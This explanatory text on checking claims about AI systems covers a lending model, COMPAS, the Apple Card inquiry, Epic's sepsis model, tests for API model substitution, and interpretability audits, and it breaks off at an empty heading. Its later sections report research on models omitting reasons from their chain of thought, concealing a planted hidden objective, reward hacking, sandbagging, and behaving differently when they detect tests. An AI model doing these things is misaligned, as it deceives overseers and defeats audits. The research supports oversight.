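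The objection holds against validation that measures only accuracy. It is weaker against testing in general, because a tester who suspects that the postcode affects a decision can change it and see whether the decision changes. Explanations can help a tester decide what to test, starting with the inputs that an explanation tool ranks highest.

Babic and colleagues accept that the reasons sometimes matter more than the results. Their example is a model that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines. Because the decision is about fairness, they would use an interpretable model from the start, with rules that everyone can know in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Lending is more like this case than like diagnosing heart rhythms, where they would accept a black box. A lender also decides who gets a benefit, and it works with structured, meaningful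 data, for which they say complex models often have little advantage. So a lender could not use their paper to defend an opaque model merely by showing that the model had passed its tests.

### One person's decision

Suppose tests show that the lender's model correctly predicts repayment for 92% of borrowers. Validation isn't designed to show whether the refused applicant is one of the 8% it gets wrong, and the figure gives her nothing to dispute. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy, since thorough evaluation should be the default and people can discuss separately whether a particular use also needs explanations. Decisions that people have a legal right to contest clearly do need them.

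The experiments on AI advice do not count against this, because the applicant has a different task from the loan officer. The officer has to predict whether she will repay, while she has to find out whether the lender has treated her correctly, and she knows things about herself that are not available to the officer or the model. If the lender tells her that it refused her because of a bankruptcy in 2021, and she has never been bankrupt, she can easily spot the mistake. Fok and Weld's theory therefore gives some support to explanations for applicants, as long as they name facts that the applicant can check.

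Such an explanation also has to be faithful to the model, whereas an officer choosing between two answers could use one that wasn't. The lender can check whether the bankruptcy mattered by running the corrected application through the same model. Babic and colleagues similarly suggest letting users request outputs for altered inputs. The applicant would then have an explanation and evidence that it was true, though she would still have to trust whoever ran the model.

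## Checking claims by testing a model from outside

Auditors can test many claims about a model without understanding how it works. They need either query access or a complete record of the model's past decisions. They have to word the claim exactly, decide which cases it covers, draw a random sample of those cases, and work out how far the sample's result could be from the true value for all of them.

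### How many cases an auditor needs

Claim 2 is that the lender's approval rates for men and women differ by at most three percentage points. Before testing it, the auditor must decide which applicants to include. They could be everyone who applied in 2026 or only those who asked for more than £5,000, and the gap may differ between the two groups. If the lender hands over every decision from the chosen period, the auditor can calculate the gap directly, as with the 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose approval rates differed by 2.5 points.

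If those 2,000 people were only a random sample of a much larger number, the gap among all applicants could be quite different. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far off a sample is likely to be. Let p be the true approval rate in one group and p̂ the rate in a random sample of n people. The chance that the two differ by e or more is at most

2 × exp(−2ne²).

To keep that chance down to d, the auditor needs

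n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For an error below one percentage point, e is 0.01, and for 95% confidence, d is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives 18,445 cases after rounding up. This number doesn't depend on the total number of applicants or the true rate. That generality makes the inequality cautious, and the usual bell-curve approximation gives 9,604 cases for the same margin.

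Claim 2 is about a gap between two rates, so both samples contribute to the error. The same reasoning gives n ≥ ln(2/d)/e² in each group, or 36,889 men and 36,889 women for a margin of one point. With 1,000 of each, the margin is 6.1 points, so a sample gap of 2.5 points in men's favor is compatible with a true gap anywhere from 3.6 points in women's favor to 8.6 points in men's.

Even a margin of one point is too wide, because the true gap could still be as high as 3.5 points. The auditor needs a margin of half a point, and halving the margin quadruples the sample, to 147,556 men and as many women. Few lenders have that many applicants to sample from, so counting every decision is usually the better way to check claim 2.

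Claim 3, that changing the postcode alone never changes a decision, needs a different calculation because failures may be rare. Suppose the auditor draws applications at random, changes only the postcode on each, and finds that no decision changes. If the true rate of changed decisions were p, the chance of n clean trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so about 30,000 clean trials support a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This doesn't prove claim 3, because a lender with a million applications a year could still make almost 100 decisions that depend on the postcode.

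If the decision did change in one trial and the lender weakened its claim to say that fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions change, the auditor would need about 47,000 trials with no second change to support it.

Both calculations hold only for the population that the auditor sampled. If the lender starts advertising to students in April, the auditor can learn little about them from a sample of March applicants. The results also depend on how the auditor chooses new postcodes. If the model penalises one postcode out of 10,000 and the auditor picks replacements at random, most trials will not involve it. An auditor who suspects a particular postcode should test it deliberately, although the result will not estimate the overall rate.

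Records of past decisions and query access suit different claims. The records show what happened to real applicants, but they seldom contain two applications that differ only in postcode, so they are of little use for claim 3. With query access, the auditor can create such pairs. To estimate approval rates, though, the auditor also needs a set of realistic applications and must know each applicant's sex, even if the form doesn't include it.

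### Two measures of fairness in the COMPAS dispute

A large sample does not help if two sides use the same word for different quantities. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study for the news organisation ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) examined the risk tool from the *Loomis* case. They compared the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years.

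ProPublica's best-known result is that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. These percentages are the *false positive rates* for each group. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving a low-risk rating to 48% of those who did reoffend, compared with 28% of Black defendants who did.

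The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group who reoffend. It defended COMPAS on the ground of *predictive parity*, which means that the people a tool flags as risky go on to reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

An invented example shows that both sides could be right about the numbers. Each group has 100 people. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

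| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The tool meets the vendor's standard exactly, yet people in group A who would never have reoffended are four times as likely to get a bad rating. The general formula is

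false positive rate = s × (1 − v)/v × b/(1 − b),

where b is the base rate, s the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. If s and v are the same for both groups and b is not, the false positive rates have to differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. No amount of engineering gets round this.

Nobody can verify that COMPAS "treats both groups equally" until someone has chosen a measure of equal treatment. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge interpreting a score has good reason to care about what it predicts. Data on more defendants would make both figures more precise but wouldn't settle which one to use.

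The choice of measure also affects how much a mistake in the data matters. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data inflated the share of reoffenders to 45.1%, and a simple correction lowers it to 36.2%. The mistake affected the share of flagged people who reoffended but had little effect on the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. If someone counted every reoffender in group B twice, 24 of 32 flagged people would seem to reoffend, or 75% instead of 60%, but the false positive rate would still be 8 out of 80.

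Claim 2 at least specifies a measure, but it covers only approval rates. It could be true even if, among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refused many more women than men. The lender's records could not show this, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. But two couples can't show whether a bank treats women worse in general, and New York's financial regulator decided to investigate that question.

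For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints. It used regression, a statistical method that can compare women with men while holding other factors constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination, or of neutral policies with unlawfully unequal effects.

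The department also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained. In every case the bank identified lawful factors, such as credit score, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and its lack of transparency towards applicants, who could have had these reasons much earlier.

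The regression tested a different claim from claim 2. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants with long credit histories and 40% of those with short ones, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women have long histories, the lender approves 58% of men and 52% of women. A regression that holds credit history constant would find no difference between the sexes, but the approval rates differ by six points, so claim 2 is false.

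The department has reason to compare people with similar credit records, because the law allows lenders to offer different terms based on real differences in creditworthiness. But this comparison takes the records as given, and the department itself noted that income, assets and credit history often reflect the country's history of racial and gender discrimination. If couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name, the regression treats the wife's thinner credit record as a legitimate reason for a lower limit.

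With so many applicants, sampling error was probably small, and the result depended mainly on which characteristics the department held constant. Its report does not list them or give approval rates or margins of error, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. The public has to take the regulator's word for the result, which is still a real improvement on taking the bank's, because the regulator was not selling the card.

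### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals can compare a model's predictions with what happened to their patients. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, but any hospital that used it could test it with just the scores and medical records it already had.

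Researchers usually report how well such a model separates patients as its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Outside tests of the first version, including a well-known one that Wong and others published in 2021, produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

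Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which learns from each hospital's own patients. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems while the old version ran silently. They suspected that the old version had done poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so she learns little from an alarm at that point.

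For each health system, they set the alarm at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC of version 2 | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

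Epic's figures for the new version held up reasonably well, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. Still, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but more false alarms for each true alarm than Oregon, largely because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. Base rates matter here for the same reason as in the COMPAS dispute.

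The results also depend on the prediction window and the definition of sepsis. The table covers sepsis at any later point in the visit. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to follow up 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained version 2 on the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues used the same definition, so a hospital that diagnoses sepsis differently may get different results.

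On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the scores were unstable at that stage. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remainder means catching about 42% of the original cases. Epic's reason may be sound, but a vendor that helps decide which cases count can improve its model's measured performance.

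A good result at one hospital may not hold at another. Catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or give its staff too many alarms. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. Results also depend on the model's version. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, so the better results for its replacement do not apply to their patients.

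### Whether a paid service runs the advertised model

Claim 4 is that the model in use is the one the auditor examined. Customers of language models have much the same problem of knowing which model is running. Most reach a model through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests to a company's servers and gets text back. Often another company resells that access. Either company could save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

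Comparing single answers would not reveal this, because a language model usually gives a different answer each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers. They sent the same prompts repeatedly to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to a prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same character, and they combined these similarities into one number:

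difference = (average similarity among the trusted answers) + (average similarity among the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two collections).

If the same model produced both collections, the result should be close to zero. To see how large the result can get by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation on pairs of collections that both came from the trusted copy.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, a version of this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change to the model. The changes included quantization (storing the weights less precisely to cut costs). The researchers then tested 31 API services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each service offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so a trusted copy was available. Eleven of the 31 differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost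 less than a dollar. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says no company saw the results before publication.

Newer tests are cheaper and also work on models whose weights are secret, as long as the developer's own API can serve as the trusted copy. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, distinguished the study's 16 models well, even those from the same developer. An audit cost less than five cents for the four models the researchers priced.

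*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. A model may give the same wrong number every time for an obscure fact, while other models give different numbers. The test detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 cases without a substitution. Of 28 real services tested, seven did not match the model they advertised.

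A mismatch is weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem, because honest companies also run the same model in different ways. They may choose different randomness settings or add hidden instructions to each request. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found measurable differences in 14. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a substitute from the right model with changed settings. The distinction matters a great deal to a company accused of fraud, but it may not matter for claim 4, since an auditor would want to know about either.

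*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a service sometimes substitutes another model for the one it advertises, while allowing for honest differences in settings. Changed settings tend to make all the answers more likely or all of them less likely under the advertised model, while occasional substitution adds a few answers that the advertised model would hardly ever write. The test corrects for the overall shift, then counts the odd answers that remain. On 26 honest services, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

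The test can also detect substitution when a company reroutes only some requests. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, it had a median 99% chance of detecting this across 16 combinations of model and settings. When the researchers adjusted the test by Gao and colleagues to tolerate as much honest variation, it never detected a substitution at that rate. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It also requires the weights of the advertised model, so it can't check a model whose weights are secret.

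An auditor can sometimes estimate what share of requests a company reroutes to a substitute model. Suppose that 2% of the real model's answers look odd, compared with 42% of the substitute's and 14% of the service's. The estimated share is (14 − 2)/(42 − 2), or 30%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used this method to estimate the true share to within four percentage points, for substitutes whose behaviour they had measured beforehand.

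The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers that had been used in 187 academic papers. They ran an identity test on 24 models from three resellers, and 11 failed. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, than like GPT-5. They also ran the test on six services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly failed genuine models 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. They treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof.

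Their results also show why a model's identity and its performance need separate tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish the cause.

All of these tests become much less reliable if the company tries to defeat them. It can recognise likely test questions, answer them with the real model, and give ordinary customers the cheap one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) concluded that no software method available to users was robust against a determined provider. The tests from 2026 are better at finding partial substitution, and Fang and colleagues designed questions that resemble ordinary requests and are easy to replace. But they say their method gives no guarantee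 against a company that can recognise every test question.

The lender's model is easier to check than a language model, because a credit model normally gives the same application the same score every time. An auditor could submit 1,000 test applications in March, save the scores, and submit the same applications again in April. Any changed score would show that the system had changed. If all the scores matched, the auditor would know that the March model, or one very like it, was still scoring the test applications.

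The refused applicant needs to know which model decided her application. If the lender recorded her score to six decimal places at the time, the auditor can run her application through the audited model and compare the scores. An exact match would be good evidence for claim 4, provided the lender could not have written the record afterwards. A match would be very weak evidence if the lender recorded only "refused", since many other models would have refused her too.

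### What query access leaves unchecked

Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point about claim 2, because reading the lender's code would not reveal the approval rates. The argument is much weaker for failures that auditors do not know to look for.

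A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, including planted ones. Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone who names a certain small employer, and one applicant in a million names it. In 30,000 random trials, the auditor has about a 3% chance of seeing any such application. The sampling bound would still be correct because the failure is rare, but it would not help the applicants who are refused.

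The auditor's choice of inputs can also bias the results. A model may pass a simple statistical test of fairness while relying on reasoning that the auditor would reject. A developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the model's answers to the tested cases without fixing the fault. Auditors with only query access also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If the lender blocks some applications before they reach the model, the auditor sees only the combined result of the filter and the model, and may blame the wrong one.

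*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least query access. Query access lets auditors try new inputs, which past records do not, and it works for any kind of model. It also carries less risk than giving outsiders deeper access. These are good reasons to insist on it even when the developer refuses everything else. But the paper overstates the reliability of the results when it describes them as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is true only if the system responds to an auditor's queries as it would to anyone else's and does not change after the audit.

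Developers can replace a model overnight, and a reseller that passes a test one week may switch suppliers the next. Auditors can reduce this risk by repeating their tests without warning, through an ordinary customer's account. Unannounced tests are less effective with language models because some behave differently when they detect a test from the content of a request.

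## Checking claims by looking inside language models

An auditor who tests a model from outside has to guess which inputs matter. This is much harder for a language model than for a credit model, because a credit model reads a fixed set of fields, such as income and postcode, while a language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 pieces, so an auditor can try only a tiny share of them. Language models also write reasons for their answers, which would save auditors a lot of work if the reasons were reliably true.

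Suppose the lender replaces its credit model with a language model that reads the whole application, including a covering letter, and writes a decision with reasons. An auditor can still test claim 3 by changing the postcode on the form, but the letter may mention a school or bus route that reveals the neighbourhood, so the model could favour some districts and still pass. Claim 1, that the model refused the applicant because of a short credit history, now comes from the model itself, and nobody has shown that the reasons it writes match the calculation that produced its decision.

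An auditor with inside access can try to check such statements by reading the model's internal activity and altering it.

### Whether written reasons are faithful

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested these steps in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint pointing to a particular answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. Another was a message suggesting that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to a system.

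If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint appeared, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. The researchers counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint, correcting for switches that would have happened by chance. Averaged over six kinds of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude and 39% for R1. For the hint about unauthorised access, it was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions.

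The researchers also tried to make Claude's reasoning more faithful by training the model on harder problems, where writing out the steps helps to reach the right answer. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

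So a factor can decide a model's answer without appearing in its written reasons. The experiment does not show that the models left out the hints to deceive anyone. Hints are also unusually easy to use without writing anything down. If a problem takes many steps, a model may have to write them out, and then the text should reveal more.

This defence of written reasoning is getting weaker as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks the trend could continue, and its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade.

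In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a formula to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number but never mentioned the reward. The behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt, so the case is weak evidence of how often such omissions happen, but it gives researchers a known influence to look for inside the model.

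### Linear probes

A language model passes each word piece through dozens of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for that piece, often several thousand, called an *activation vector*. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. To find out whether the lender's model infers an applicant's neighbourhood from her letter, an auditor would take four steps.

1. Collect letters from two districts and label each with its district.
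2. Run the letters through the model and record the activation vector h at a chosen layer.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) is close to 1 for letters from one district and close to 0 for the other.
4. Test the probe on letters that played no part in the fitting.

Here w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. If h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1.5, 1, −2) and b = 0, the sum would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probe would give a probability of 73%.

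If the probe does well on new letters, the activity contains information that distinguishes the districts, but the model may not use that information for its decision. It might process the address only because it has to write a reply to it. The probe may also have picked up something that correlates with the label, such as a writing style more common in one district, so the auditor should test it on letters where that feature and the label don't match.

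Probes take little compute to run once trained, which makes them attractive for monitoring a model as it runs. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found an internal signal that accompanies the cheating and proposes to monitor it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but outsiders with a suitable model could repeat such a test.

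A probe answers only the question that its labels pose. An auditor who never thought of neighbourhoods would not train one to detect them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a way of finding concepts in a model's activity without choosing them beforehand. Earlier research had suggested that individual neurons, the units whose values make up part of the activity, often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of *features*, which researchers hope will each stand for one concept. (These are internal features, unlike the inputs that LIME and SHAP score.) It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

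f = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here x is the activation vector, f is a long list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first part is the reconstruction error, which grows as x̂ gets further from x. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x very well by using thousands of features at once, but nobody could read the result. The usual design fixes the length of each feature's output vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the outputs.

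λ sets the balance between reconstruction error and total feature strength. Suppose one description of a vector uses three features, with an error of 0.30 and a total strength of 4, and another uses forty, with an error of 0.10 and a total strength of 12. If λ is 0.05, their losses are 0.50 and 0.70, so training favours the short description. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.34 and 0.22, so it favours the long one. The list of "concepts" an auditor gets therefore depends partly on settings such as λ.

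Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If a feature responds to passages about bankruptcy, they might label it "bankruptcy", though it could also respond to something else those passages share. Because the reconstruction is never perfect, the features don't capture some of the activity.

The autoencoder can only learn from the text its developers train it on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model they were investigating, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the model's planted fault. An auditor of the lender's model could have the same difficulty if the vendor handed over the weights but withheld the training data.

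Single neurons may be more useful than researchers once thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. If these results hold in larger models, auditors could skip some of the training that probes and autoencoders need.

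### Interventions

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe or an autoencoder has found, researchers change the internal activity and watch the output. This is called *steering* when they add a chosen direction to the activation vector h:

h → h + α × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The vector v might be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of texts. ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the size of the push relative to that length. In a related method, *activation patching*, researchers replace part of the activity with a value recorded on another input.

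Anthropic used an intervention to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to people who announced harmful plans. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly without such an announcement, but only 48.1% correctly when a statement of harmful intent came first. The researchers traced the drop to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. Features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer.

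Anthropic's researchers then turned down a single refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. A correlation between the feature and wrong answers could have had another cause, such as the harmful wording itself. The intervention changed only the feature, not the wording, so it is much better evidence that the feature contributed to the wrong answers. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of question.

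*The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) compares probing to recording the activity of a single nerve cell, and patching to studies of brain damage, where researchers infer what a region does from what a patient can no longer do. Damage to one region can disturb others, and similarly, a strong push can put a model into a state that no real input would produce, so researchers should also try pushes of the same size in random directions for comparison.

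For the lender, a probe that reads the neighbourhood from the letter would be a reason to investigate. If the auditor then shifts the model's activity along the neighbourhood direction and refusals become approvals, while random shifts of the same size change nothing, this is strong evidence that the model uses neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood shift changes nothing, the evidence that the model doesn't use neighbourhood is much weaker, because the model may hold the same information at another layer or in a form the probe did not learn to read.

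### Translating activity into text

A probe returns a number and an autoencoder returns a list of features, which someone still has to interpret. Several newer tools produce sentences instead. *LatentQA* introduced a decoder that answers open-ended questions about a model's activity, and later researchers call such decoders *activation oracles*. Developers train them on activity whose meaning they think they know, for example because they gave the model a known instruction. A question can also suggest its own answer, so a decoder asked whether the model represents a user as Russian might produce a plausible "yes" from the question alone.

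Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid both difficulties with *natural language autoencoders*, which need neither labels nor questions. Each consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. A *verbalizer* turns an activation vector h into a short text z. A *reconstructor* sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

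where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average vector. If V is 1 and L is 0.3, the share is 0.7. Their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score makes up for the lack of a known correct explanation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But the two models could in principle achieve this with a private code that means something different to a human reader. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French, which should have destroyed any such code, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

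Readable explanations can still be false. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. It got the general theme right, as it often did even when details were wrong. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring word pieces were also more likely to be true. The researchers found these patterns by comparing explanations with the text. They have no such record of what a model "believes", so they don't know whether the same patterns hold for claims about its internal state.

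The best cases therefore treat the explanations as leads and confirm them by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such conversation, the explanations kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the prompt contained any reasonable clue to that. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

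They also tested explanations by editing them. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model planned to end the second with "rabbit", according to the explanation. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, turned both versions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. The new rhyme took effect about half the time. For the odd-number task, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations that described the formula, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. The first edit could have simply pushed the model toward the word "mouse", but that objection doesn't apply to the second, which inserted no odd numbers.

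Auditors would particularly like to know when a model treats a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 by reading explanations at 50 random points in each response. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, and in seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned a test. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions showed signs, and both were about designing evaluations. The signs also became less common, as expected, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.

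These percentages are better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model detects a test. In a well-known evaluation that gives a model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool found fewer signs of suspicion than the model had openly written, because the 50 points often missed the part of a long response where the suspicion appeared.

### A game with a planted objective

Finding a fault that researchers know nothing about is harder than confirming an internal signal they already expect. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting an objective in a model and asking other researchers to find it.

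The objective was to please *reward models*, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. The team first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a supposed study of 52 biases in reward models. Some biases were silly, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The team used the other five to test whether the model had learned the general objective. It exploited these biases too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

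Four teams of Anthropic researchers had three days to investigate the model without knowing the objective. They had to report any worrying behaviour and, if they could, its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer could.

The three teams with full access found the objective within the three days, and the fourth team did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. A conversation might turn up a recipe with unexpected chocolate, for instance, but not the reason the model added it. The teams used features connected with reward models to decide where to look, and found the explanation in the documents about biases.

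Four teams is a very small sample, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which of the two made the difference. These limits weaken the common reading of the result as a victory for interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in this early work depended crucially on access to the training data. If so, an auditor with only the weights would have been worse off than the three winning teams, though still better off than the fourth.

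A separate 2025 game dealt with *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the game's finding that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Automated auditors

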